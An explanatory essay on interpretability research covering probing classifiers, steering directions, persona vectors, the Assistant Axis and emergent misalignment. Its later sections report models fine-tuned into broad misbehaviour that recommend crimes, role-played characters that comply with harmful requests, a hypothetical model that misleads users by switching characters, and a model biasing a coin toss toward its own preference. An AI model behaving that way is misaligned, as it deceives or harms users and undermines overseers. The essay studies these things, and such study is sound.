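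As with sparse autoencoders, part of the difficulty is that she has looked at one layer's activations without looking at what later layers do with them. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might detect some other property of the request, and that property might affect both the activations and the refusal. In the three-number network, truth was decodable from the third number even though the later layers ignored that number.

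### Did the network learn it, or did the probe?

Probing became popular in research on language. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews its promise and the limitations that later studies exposed. Much of the early work concerned grammar. Researchers trained classifiers, or probes, to identify each word's part of speech from a network's activations, and took high accuracy as a sign that the network had learned parts of speech. But the probe also learns from thousands of labelled examples, which raises the question in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, "did my probe just learn the task itself?"

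Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might be a 7 and "run" a 3 wherever they occurred. The network cannot have learned these labels, because they have nothing to do with English. A probe can predict them correctly only by identifying each word from its activation and memorising that word's label. Hewitt and Liang subtracted accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity.

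A probe with a hidden layer might score 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels, while a linear probe scores 96 and 70. The first probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe. Its 97 per cent is weaker evidence about the network because it does almost as well on random labels, which the network does not encode. Hewitt and Liang advised researchers to prefer selective probes, which tended to be simple.

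Control tasks work because words recur. If each whole statement had a random label, no probe could predict the labels of new statements, so any truth probe would look highly selective. A harder control would assign the random labels to something that recurs across statements, such as the name of the city. Even then, a selective probe could respond to common belief instead of truth, since a network can learn about both.

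### Information that a limited reader can use

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argued for nearly the opposite advice. If the purpose of a probe is to find out how much information activations contain about a property, they said, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. The standard measure of the information that an activation $h$ contains about a property $Z$ is

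$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains for an ideal reader who has seen the activation. If half the statements are true, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains how a probe fits in. Its expected loss can never be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activation contains at least 0.8 bits about truth. A better probe can only raise this estimate.

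The trouble is that the true value turns out to be uninteresting. The network computes $h$ from the input text $s$, so $h$ cannot contain more information about truth than the text does:

$$I(Z; h) \le I(Z; s).$$

If different texts always produce different activations, the activations contain as much information about the label as the texts do, because a powerful enough probe could work out the text from the activation and then label the text. This is true at every layer, and it would be true of a network with random weights. Asking whether a layer contains information about grammar is then the same as asking whether sentences do.

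A better question is how much a reader with limited abilities could extract. Xu and colleagues (2020) made this precise by choosing a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers, such as all linear classifiers, and defining usable information as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$ is the lowest average loss that any reader in the family can achieve when given the activation, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the lowest any reader in the family can achieve without it. If the family contains every possible reader, the definition gives the ordinary measure of information.

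For example, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board, and used probes to look for the state of the board in its activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that the results depend heavily on the labels. Linear probes did much better when researchers labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

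A simplified example shows how a linear reader can miss information that an activation contains. Let one number in the activation be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let a second number be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when the two numbers have the same sign. If all four combinations are equally common, an unlimited reader can extract a full bit about the disc's colour, but a linear reader can extract nothing, because any weighted sum of the two numbers has the same average for black discs as for white ones. A later layer could add the numbers and drop the sign of the result, which gives 2 for black discs and 0 for white ones. This adds no information about the colour, but it lets a linear reader extract the full bit.

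If a simple probe can read a property from a network's activations, the network has kept the property in an easily readable form or converted it into one. But the researcher chose the family of probes, and the result is informative about the network only if its later layers read activations in a similar way. Even then, the result does not show that the later layers use this particular property.

### Taking the information away

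Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether a model uses a property that a probe can read, with a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear classifier to read a property, such as part of speech, from the activations of BERT, Google's language model that fills in missing words. They then removed from every activation the directions the classifier relied on. Other directions might still reveal the property, so they repeated both steps on what was left until no linear classifier did better than guessing. Finally, they let the model make its predictions from the altered activations.

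For some properties that probes had read accurately, the model's predictions hardly changed. Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on a property. This is much better evidence about what the network uses than another probe could have provided, and it counts against inferring from a high probe score that the network relies on what the probe reads.

Removing many directions could damage a model no matter what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues compared each result with the effect of projecting activations into a random subspace of the same size, as Harding notes. A small effect is also ambiguous, because the model might recover the property from a nonlinear pattern that the linear classifiers missed. Kumar et al. (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe is likely to rely partly on features unrelated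 to the concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Deleting the features such a probe uses may therefore remove something else and leave part of the concept behind.

### When an activation represents something

Neither an accurate probe nor a successful ablation comes with a definition of "represents". Harding starts from an imagined mistake. BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this suggestion, she has to know what it would be for BERT to represent a word as a verb, and to do so incorrectly. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

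1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Most philosophers would agree that carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it. *Use and usability* (2026) compares merely carrying information to the way a person's heart rate represents excitement, or green leaves represent past sunlight. A heart that races after a run doesn't misrepresent the person as excited. Information also doesn't determine what an internal state represents, because the state correlates reliably with many things at once.

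Harding turns each condition into a test. To test Information, a researcher trains a probe and checks that it works on new inputs. Use is harder to test because nobody knows how the later layers extract the property. Harding therefore uses accurate probes as stand-ins for those layers, and suggests restricting them to linear probes that are no larger than necessary. The researcher edits an activation so that all these probes' predictions of the property become less certain, while the predictions of probes for other properties barely change. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the system was using the information.

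Removing information from a model shows that the model was using it only if the predictions change in the expected way. Suppose a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent of the time, and a researcher tries to remove the information that the subject is singular. If the model then chooses "is" and "are" equally often, it was using that information. If it switches to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", its predictions have changed, but it still has the information that the subject is singular.

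To test for Misrepresentation, the researcher edits the activation in the other direction, so that the probes give the correct answer, which for "waltzes" is "noun". If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, that supports the explanation that it had misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb.

Nobody can carry out these tests perfectly, since there are too many probes and too many other properties to check. Harding accepts this and treats support for a claim about representation as a matter of degree. If two properties are so closely correlated that no one can edit one without changing the other, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. That could be the case for "truth" and "common belief" in some networks.

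The third condition is the most disputed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports it with the example of a network that labels whether two faces show the same expression. When the network treats two different expressions as the same, it is natural to say that it misrepresents them, and saying so may help explain why it gives the wrong label. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own, so a test for representation need not require that misrepresentation be possible. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a model represents less general.

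The objection about generality seems stronger. A model that represents grammatical number for verb agreement may use the same activations to choose a pronoun, and counting these as two representations would hide what they have in common. But a researcher who leaves the task out of the definition needs another way to decide whether an output has got worse. The misrepresentation condition can help to define representation even if it explains nothing by itself. Without that condition, it would be hard to distinguish a representation of truth from a state that merely varies with truth.

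"Use" in Harding's second condition means use by the network, which would happen even if nobody ran the tests. People only choose the task and decide how much evidence is enough, which Harding says will depend on what they want to explain.

### When a representation is a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require more of a representation before they count it as a belief. They look for a way that a model internally tags sentences as true or false and then uses the tag to work out what to output. They propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

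Accuracy requires that the model's apparent beliefs are mostly right on questions we would expect it to know the answer to. Sentences like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" cannot test this, since nobody could score the result. Accuracy is not enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that scored over 80 per cent on common facts, using sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

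Coherence requires that a model's apparent beliefs fit together. If a model seems to believe that Paris is in France, it should seem to disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence should not change whether the model seems to believe it. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is either even or odd, and the readings for the two sentences should reflect that. Coherence is also too weak on its own, because other properties of sentences, such as being believed by most Westerners, come close enough to satisfying it.

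Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work on every subject. If truth lies along one direction for cities and the opposite direction for numbers, the representation fails this requirement, even though a separate probe for each subject might work perfectly. The probes whose outputs reversed between "larger than" and "smaller than" failed in this way.

Finally, use requires that the representation guide what the model does, which Friedman and Duede describe as typically helping to generate the system's output. They report that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence unclear on this standard, although other work suggests that some truth representations are accurate and uniform.

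The standard called use concerns use by the network, as Harding's condition does, but usefulness to researchers affects the other standards. Herrmann and Levinstein want a candidate both to play a belief-like role in the model and to be useful to the people who study it. They admit that requiring reasonable beliefs might be more appealing philosophically than requiring accurate ones, since whoever controls a model's training text could lead it to believe falsehoods. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success. They want uniformity partly so that researchers can interpret a model and predict its behaviour across many subjects.

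A structure that played the role of belief would not meet their requirements if nobody could measure or interpret it. They need not say that the structure would stop working or would not exist, because they are proposing conditions under which it is fruitful to call something a belief. Someone who wants a definition that doesn't depend on researchers could keep the belief-like role and drop the requirement of usefulness, but she could not always apply that definition.

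The four standards may also fail to separate belief from similar states. Friedman and Duede discuss acceptance, in which someone treats a claim as a good enough basis for action without necessarily believing it. During a trial, for example, a lawyer might accept that her client is innocent. Acceptance guides behaviour, has to be fairly coherent and can extend to many subjects, but unlike belief it varies with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede think probes are too coarse to detect the difference. A researcher could raise the stakes in a prompt without changing the evidence and check whether the probe's reading changes. Learning from variation between contexts in this way is close to what Friedman and Duede recommend.

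### The best probe and the best push

Even if a network uses what a probe reads, the probe's direction may not be the best one to push along when changing the network's behaviour. Researchers often reuse probe directions in this way, but Marks and Tegmark's logistic-regression direction steered their smaller model much less effectively than the difference of means did.

A case with two numbers shows how this can happen. True statements have average activation $(1, 0)$ and false ones $(-1, 0)$, so the difference of means is $\Delta\mu = (2, 0)$. The second number has the same average for both kinds of statement. Within each kind, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together:

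$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ is called the Fisher discriminant. If the activations are normally distributed, it is the best possible linear probe. Scaled to length one, it is $(0.78, -0.62)$, which is about 39 degrees from the difference of means. It gives a large weight to the second coordinate, on which the two classes do not differ.

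That weight makes sense by analogy with two microphones, one that picks up a speaker and traffic and another that picks up only the traffic. Subtracting some of the second signal from the first makes the speaker clearer, even though the second contains no speech. Similarly, a false statement might have the activation $(0.6, 1.8)$. The positive first number alone would suggest that the statement is true, but the high second number suggests that shared variation has raised both. The probe computes $0.78 \times 0.6 - 0.62 \times 1.8 = -0.65$ and correctly classifies the statement as false.

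Now suppose that the later layers respond only to the first number. A push of length 1 along the probe's direction raises it by 0.78 and also lowers the second number by 0.62, which may disturb something else. A push of the same length along $\Delta\mu$ raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second alone. Intermediate directions come from adding a multiple of the identity matrix $I$ to the covariance:

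$$w_\lambda = \frac{(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu}{\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu\|}.$$

When $\lambda$ is 0 this is the Fisher discriminant, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the difference of means.

| $\lambda$ | Direction | Angle from $\Delta\mu$ | Statements classified correctly | Rise in first number from a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.78, −0.62) | 39° | 95% | 0.78 |
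| 1 | (0.93, −0.37) | 22° | 92% | 0.93 |
| 10 | (1.00, −0.07) | 4° | 86% | 1.00 |
| no limit | (1, 0) | 0° | 84% | 1.00 |

Ablating the two directions also gives different results. If a researcher removes the direction $(1, 0)$, the classes no longer differ on average, and a linear probe can only guess. If she removes the best probe's direction instead, a new linear probe can still classify 68 per cent of the statements correctly. This is one reason Elazar and colleagues had to keep training new classifiers and removing their directions.

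The algebra does not determine which direction steers a real network best. If the later layers computed the same weighted difference as the probe, a push of fixed length would have more effect along the probe's direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore measured both probing and steering along the whole family $w_\lambda$. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it). They studied truthfulness using questions with true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a collection designed around common misconceptions, and sentiment using positive and negative Yelp reviews.

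They needed a fair way to compare pushes, since almost any direction will do more if someone pushes harder. They steered by replacing $h$ with $h + a\|h\|w$, where $a$ sets the strength, and measured how much this changed the model's next-token predictions on a set $N$ of 200 ordinary sentences unrelated to either concept:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

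Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the predictions without and with steering, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far apart they are. For each model and concept, the comparison used the same small value of $K$ for all directions, so that no direction could do better by disturbing the model more on ordinary text.

In all three models and for both concepts, probing worked best when $\lambda$ was between one and three times the average within-class variance per dimension, which Sadeghi and Becker call $\tau$. In the two-number example, where $\tau$ is 1, the smallest $\lambda$ gave the best probe, but Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions, so their estimate of the covariance needed the correction. With the best probes, a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time. With the difference of means, the figure was 60 to 89 per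 cent. Steering was strongest at a much larger $\lambda$, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$.

For truthfulness, steering along the wrong direction was much less effective. The steering effect was the change in how strongly the model favoured the true answer over the most likely false one. Steering along the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering along the difference of means. Across the two concepts, the directions at $\tau$ had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with $\Delta\mu$, so they were 63 to 76 degrees away from it, much further than in the two-number example.

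Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each combination, they found the range of directions that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one for steering, did the same for probing, and checked which range lay closer to the difference of means. The steering range was closer in 59 of the 60, though in four of these the two ranges overlapped. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where pushing along the difference of means did not make the model favour true answers.

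The results for sentiment are less clear. At the main layer, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and some directions in between steered 27 to 56 per cent better. Much of this seems to have come from using long review extracts for the probe and short ones for steering. With matched texts, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ steered only 22 to 54 per cent as well as the difference of means, and the advantage of the intermediate directions disappeared in two models. The best steering direction still lay closer to the difference of means than the best probe did.

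A third concept, "unknown", covered questions that a model could not answer correctly. Pushing towards it made models say "I don't know" more often. On questions where a model had been giving inconsistent wrong answers, using the difference of means raised the rate of such replies by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, and using the probe's direction raised it by 32. In Qwen the figures were 30 and 28, and in Gemma both were 18. So the best probe's direction is not always poor for steering, and a researcher has to check.

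These results cover three concepts, three models of similar size and one collection of questions about truth. Sadeghi and Becker computed their probes from a formula, and note that a trained logistic-regression probe can find a different direction when there are more dimensions than examples. With Marks and Tegmark's trained probes, the split nearly vanished in the larger model. Steering along two directions can also disturb a model equally on ordinary sentences but unequally on the task. Within these limits, the finding that reading and steering favour different parts of the family is well supported. It also appeared in the four cases where the researchers could compare directions fairly while rotating activations instead of adding to them. How much steering strength a researcher loses by using the probe's direction is far less certain.

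One might reply that there is still only one truthfulness direction, the difference of means, and that the probe is just a good way of detecting it. The algebra gives this some support, because multiplying the Fisher discriminant by the covariance recovers the difference of means:

$$\Sigma\,(\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu) = \Delta\mu.$$

Sadeghi and Becker could also predict roughly where steering would work best by assuming that only the part of a push that lies along $\Delta\mu$ has any effect. The prediction was less accurate for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, where pushing at right angles to $\Delta\mu$ seemed to help as well.

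On this view, though, the probe's weights partly describe the researcher's texts. If she had chosen statements for which the covariance was −0.8 instead of 0.8, the best probe in the two-number example would have been $(0.78, 0.62)$, 77 degrees away from the first, even though the network and the difference between the classes would have been the same. Poulis and colleagues define the truth direction as a probe's weight vector, so by their definition the truth direction would have changed, which is hard to accept if the phrase is supposed to name a part of the network.

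People who use "the truthfulness direction" for both vectors are therefore likely to mislead each other in trained models, as in the three-number network. Someone building a monitor for deception only needs to read the model's activations, so it helps that her probe gives weight to background variation. She still needs separate evidence that the probe detects deception. Someone who wants to make a model more truthful should try the difference of means as well, and Sadeghi and Becker advise against steering with a probe's direction before checking how well it steers.

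## What a persona is: a character, a direction or a cause

"The evil persona" may not name a vector, whereas "the truthfulness direction" always does, even when two researchers mean different vectors by it. "The evil persona" can mean a character, such as a villain the reader recognises in a model's answers, or a direction or region in activation space. It can also mean a common cause, something inside the model that makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that nobody has yet defined "persona" precisely for language models, and that researchers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character".

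Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for another. For example, a model fine-tuned (trained further) on wrong advice about car maintenance might suggest robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asks for quick ways to make money. A reader recognises a villain in these answers. A researcher then finds a direction along which the model's activations have shifted. When she adds that direction to an ordinary model, it talks like a villain too, and she reports that an evil persona caused the first model's bad advice.

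The activations may have shifted only because they reflected villainous text the model had already written. Steering shows that the direction can produce villainous answers, but the fine-tuning may have produced them in another way. A researcher would have a stronger case that the direction caused the behaviour if removing it from the fine-tuned model stopped the behaviour, and a stronger one still if she had found the direction before the fine-tuning.

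### What the text shows

The character in the text is a poor guide to what is active inside the model. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare a model acting as the usual Assistant with the same model playing other characters. One latent, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for all five characters tested. Another, which introduces the model's identity as an artificial system, was active in 47 to 98.9 per cent of samples from the four role-played characters. As with truthfulness, what evokes a character can also differ from what is active when the model plays it. Some latents brought out the Assistant when the researchers steered with them, but were not mainly active when the model was acting as the Assistant.

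Characters can also differ less than they seem to. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes characters that share one model and set of tools and differ only in their written persona. They differed sharply in tone, humour and how much they told the user, but their core advice was much the same.

Two models can also make equally false claims for different reasons. *When role playing do models believe what they say* quotes an exchange in which a role-playing model, challenged by a user, dropped a claim about the luminiferous ether, the medium physicists once thought carried light. When challenged in the same way, models fine-tuned into broad misbehaviour stood by their harmful claims about half the time.

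### How researchers make a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to get from a description of a trait to a direction. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who reuse the procedure in *PERSONA*, describe it in steps:

1. The researcher writes a description of a trait, such as "evil".
2. A language model turns the description into five pairs of instructions (one of each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its absence), forty questions, and a rubric for scoring answers.
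3. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction. A second model acts as judge and scores each answer from 0 to 100 by the rubric.
4. The researcher averages the activations over each answer, then takes the difference of means between answers with the trait and answers without it.
5. She does this at every layer and keeps the vector from the layer where it works best.

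In the notation of Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), whose audit *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* comes up again below, the vector for trait $t$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x),$$

where $D_t^+$ and $D_t^-$ are the answers with and without the trait, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation over answer $x$. Unlike the statements that researchers used to find truth directions, these texts come from the model itself.

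The researcher's description of the trait shapes the instructions, the questions and the rubric. Moskvoretskii and colleagues keep only answers that the judge, using that rubric, rates as both coherent and expressive of the trait. The judge's scores are also used later to determine whether steering has worked. So when researchers report that the evil vector makes a model more evil, they mean that it raises the judge's score for the trait as they first described it.

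It is not wholly built in, because the test can fail. Feng and colleagues steered the model on held-out questions without telling it to show any trait. At the strongest setting, the score for "careless" rose from 2.8 to 96.2, but the score for "self-interested" rose only from 7.7 to 20.8. They also checked their judge against human experts and other models. Those checks show that the judge applies the description as others would, but not that the vector contains only what the description mentions.

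A persona vector for evil could also contain another trait, such as theatrical style. Imagine activations with two numbers, the first for harmful content and the second for theatrical style. When told to be evil, a model writes like a stage villain, and its answers average $(3, 4)$. Its ordinary answers average $(0, 0)$. The persona vector is the difference between these averages, $(3, 4)$, or $(0.6, 0.8)$ at length one. A harmless ghost story at $(0, 5)$ projects to 4.0 and a quietly fraudulent investment plan at $(3, 0)$ to only 1.8, so a monitor built on this vector would rate the ghost story as more than twice as evil as the fraud. Steering would not reveal the problem, because adding the vector does increase harmful content, and the judge would rate the answers as more evil. The researcher could find the problem by adding prompts for a character who is theatrical and kind.

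Something like this may happen in real models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared persona vectors with the directions in a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder trained on two models together. The evil vector's closest match was a feature for torture and sadistic violence, with a cosine of 0.354, and features for manipulation and for prompts that attack a model's safeguards also contributed. A feature for elaborate, dramatic prose was among the ten closest to both the evil vector and a vector for hallucination, or making things up. No persona tested had a best match with a cosine above 0.38. The evil vector therefore looks more like a mixture of the model's features than a single one, though a crosscoder's dictionary is no more certain to be the right set of features than a sparse autoencoder's.

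### The Assistant Axis

Chen and colleagues' procedure needs someone to choose a trait. *The Assistant Axis* used it on a large scale to see whether characters are arranged in a way that nobody had specified. The researchers had a language model help them list 275 roles, from "gamer" to "hive", and write five instructions for each. Three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) then answered 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge sorted the answers by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. Averaging each role's activations separately for the full and partial answers gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

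The researchers looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. The roles had nearly the same arrangement along the first direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The ordinary Assistant was 3 per cent of the way in from one end of this direction and far from the ends of all the others. The researchers had not used the Assistant to find the direction, so this is good evidence that a model's characters vary mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

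The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis a second way, as the average activation for the Assistant minus the average activation for fully played roles. In the middle layer, its cosine with the main direction was above 0.71, so the two could be almost 45 degrees apart. Both worked about equally well for changing behaviour. The term "Assistant Axis" therefore has two definitions that are close enough for practical purposes. The researchers recommend the second because another model's main direction might represent something else.

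Steering away from the Assistant changed who the model claimed to be. Under an instruction to act as an economist, Qwen normally explained that it was a language model from Alibaba, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The researchers also limited how far activations could move from the Assistant's end, using

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\; 0),$$

where $v$ is the axis at length one. If the threshold $\tau$ is 2 and an activation projects to −1, the formula adds $3v$ and brings the projection up to 2. An activation that already projects above 2 stays as it was. When users told a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the model's scores on tests of ability.

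All this supports a claim about a direction. The paper also makes a claim about a cause, that models behave harmfully when they "drift" from the Assistant persona, and the evidence for this is more mixed. A model's position on the axis after one message correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it complied with a harmful request in the next. But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, and only the demon often complied, so distance from the Assistant leaves out something important about the character. The user's latest message predicted most of the variation in the model's position on the axis ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but little of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer ($R^2$ of 0.10). A model that simply responded to each message in kind, without the gradual movement and momentum that "drift" suggests, would look much the same, although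 earlier answers do influence what a user writes next.

Adding the axis to models that had never been trained as assistants also made their text more likely to describe a therapist or a consultant and less likely to describe someone with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the Assistant inherits much from helpful human characters and becomes associated with being an AI later. They also think the Assistant probably does not correspond to one direction, since some of it may be nonlinear or present only in the weights.

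### Persona features in emergent misalignment

The model that suggested robbing a bank was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its behavior is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. To look for the cause, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of incorrect answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning.

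Wang and colleagues took 1,000 candidates from the latents whose activity had risen most over 44 test questions. They steered with each and kept the ten that most increased misaligned answers while leaving the text coherent. Steering in the opposite direction suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The latent with the tenth-largest rise in activity had the largest effect. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in conversations it responded to attempts to make a model adopt a persona without rules. They called it the "toxic persona" latent because of this consistent link with one type of character.

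Wang and colleagues chose the ten latents for their effect on misalignment, so that effect alone cannot show that the latents are personas. The latents' link with characters is stronger evidence, because it played no part in the selection, but it is uneven. Several of the ten concern sarcasm, and the researchers describe others as "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", which are hardly characters.

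No single latent accounted for everything the models did wrong. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Different training sets produced different patterns of bad behaviour, and none matched the effect of any single latent. If "the misaligned persona" means one common cause, these results count against it and fit a family of related causes better.

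Wang and colleagues propose a common cause as a plausible explanation. In their account, a model learns many characters during its original training, and fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies the characters who would give it, along with everything else they tend to do. The activity of latent 10 separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. It also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before their tests detected any misbehaviour, so it is useful as a warning regardless of what it represents.

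Later work strengthens the causal claim. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62 per cent of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified its subspace before anyone had made a misaligned model, and compared its effects with those of random subspaces of the same size. This answers the worry that the direction merely describes villainous text after the fact. The cause could still be something simpler than a character, such as a general readiness to give bad answers.

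### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues extend the common-cause explanation into a general account of AI assistants. They distinguish the Assistant, a character whose words the language model predicts, from the AI assistant, which is the whole system. They think later training works mainly by refining the Assistant, so for any training example they suggest asking what sort of character would give this answer to this input. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

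A strict version treats training as updating probabilities. If $c$ is a possible character and a model trains on answer $y$ to input $x$, then

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c).$$

With invented numbers, let the Assistant be a careful helper with probability 0.99 and a saboteur with probability 0.01. Asked for ordinary code, the helper writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time and the saboteur 50 per cent. After one insecure example, the probability of the saboteur is

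$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.34,$$

and after a second it is 0.96. If the user had asked for insecure code, and both characters would have supplied it equally often, the probability would have stayed at 0.01. This is what researchers find. Training on insecure code that nobody requested makes models broadly misaligned, and adding a request for it to the same examples prevents this.

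The account also applies to stranger results. Researchers trained a model on documents stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, began to give the number of US states as 38, as a nineteenth-century author might.

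Marks and colleagues find their account a useful mental model but are unsure how complete it is. In one view they describe, the language model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. In the opposite view, the model has no goals and is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. In an intermediate view, a simple mechanism might choose which character to play. They imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Someone trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system misleads its users although neither character lies, so an investigator who looked only for a deceptive persona would find none.

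In their shorter summary, they are confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it fully explains that behavior or will remain true as later training grows. Even a partial account can help developers choose training data, but making a system safe just by giving the Assistant good intentions requires a complete one.

### What would refute it

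Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona would count against their account, though they find individual cases hard to judge. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, worked out that it was, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the underlying model was trying and failing to portray a consistent character, as an author who doesn't know physics may write a physicist badly. This explanation is reasonable, but it could excuse almost any failure, so it needs an independent check. One way to check is to test the model's other characters, since they should all lack any ability that the model lacks.

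In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task it prefers and a harmful one it strongly disprefers. It made the coin land on the preferred side 88 per cent of the time and on the other side 1 per cent, even though the Assistant was not speaking. Before its later training, the model had typically given both sides about equal probability. The language model may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other speakers. Marks and colleagues show how each view can explain the result, so the result does not show which is right.

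The account is easier to refute if someone names the character in advance. Insecure code might come from a malicious programmer, a sarcastic one or an incompetent one, and someone who chooses after seeing the result can always pick the one that matches. *Story Imprinting* (2026) avoids this by training models on stories about rival characters, for example helpful ones and dismissive ones, who react differently to the same trigger. The Assistant picked up the reactions of the characters most like itself. When a prompt made it sarcastic, sarcastic characters influenced it more. If both rivals had influenced it equally, the account would clearly have failed.

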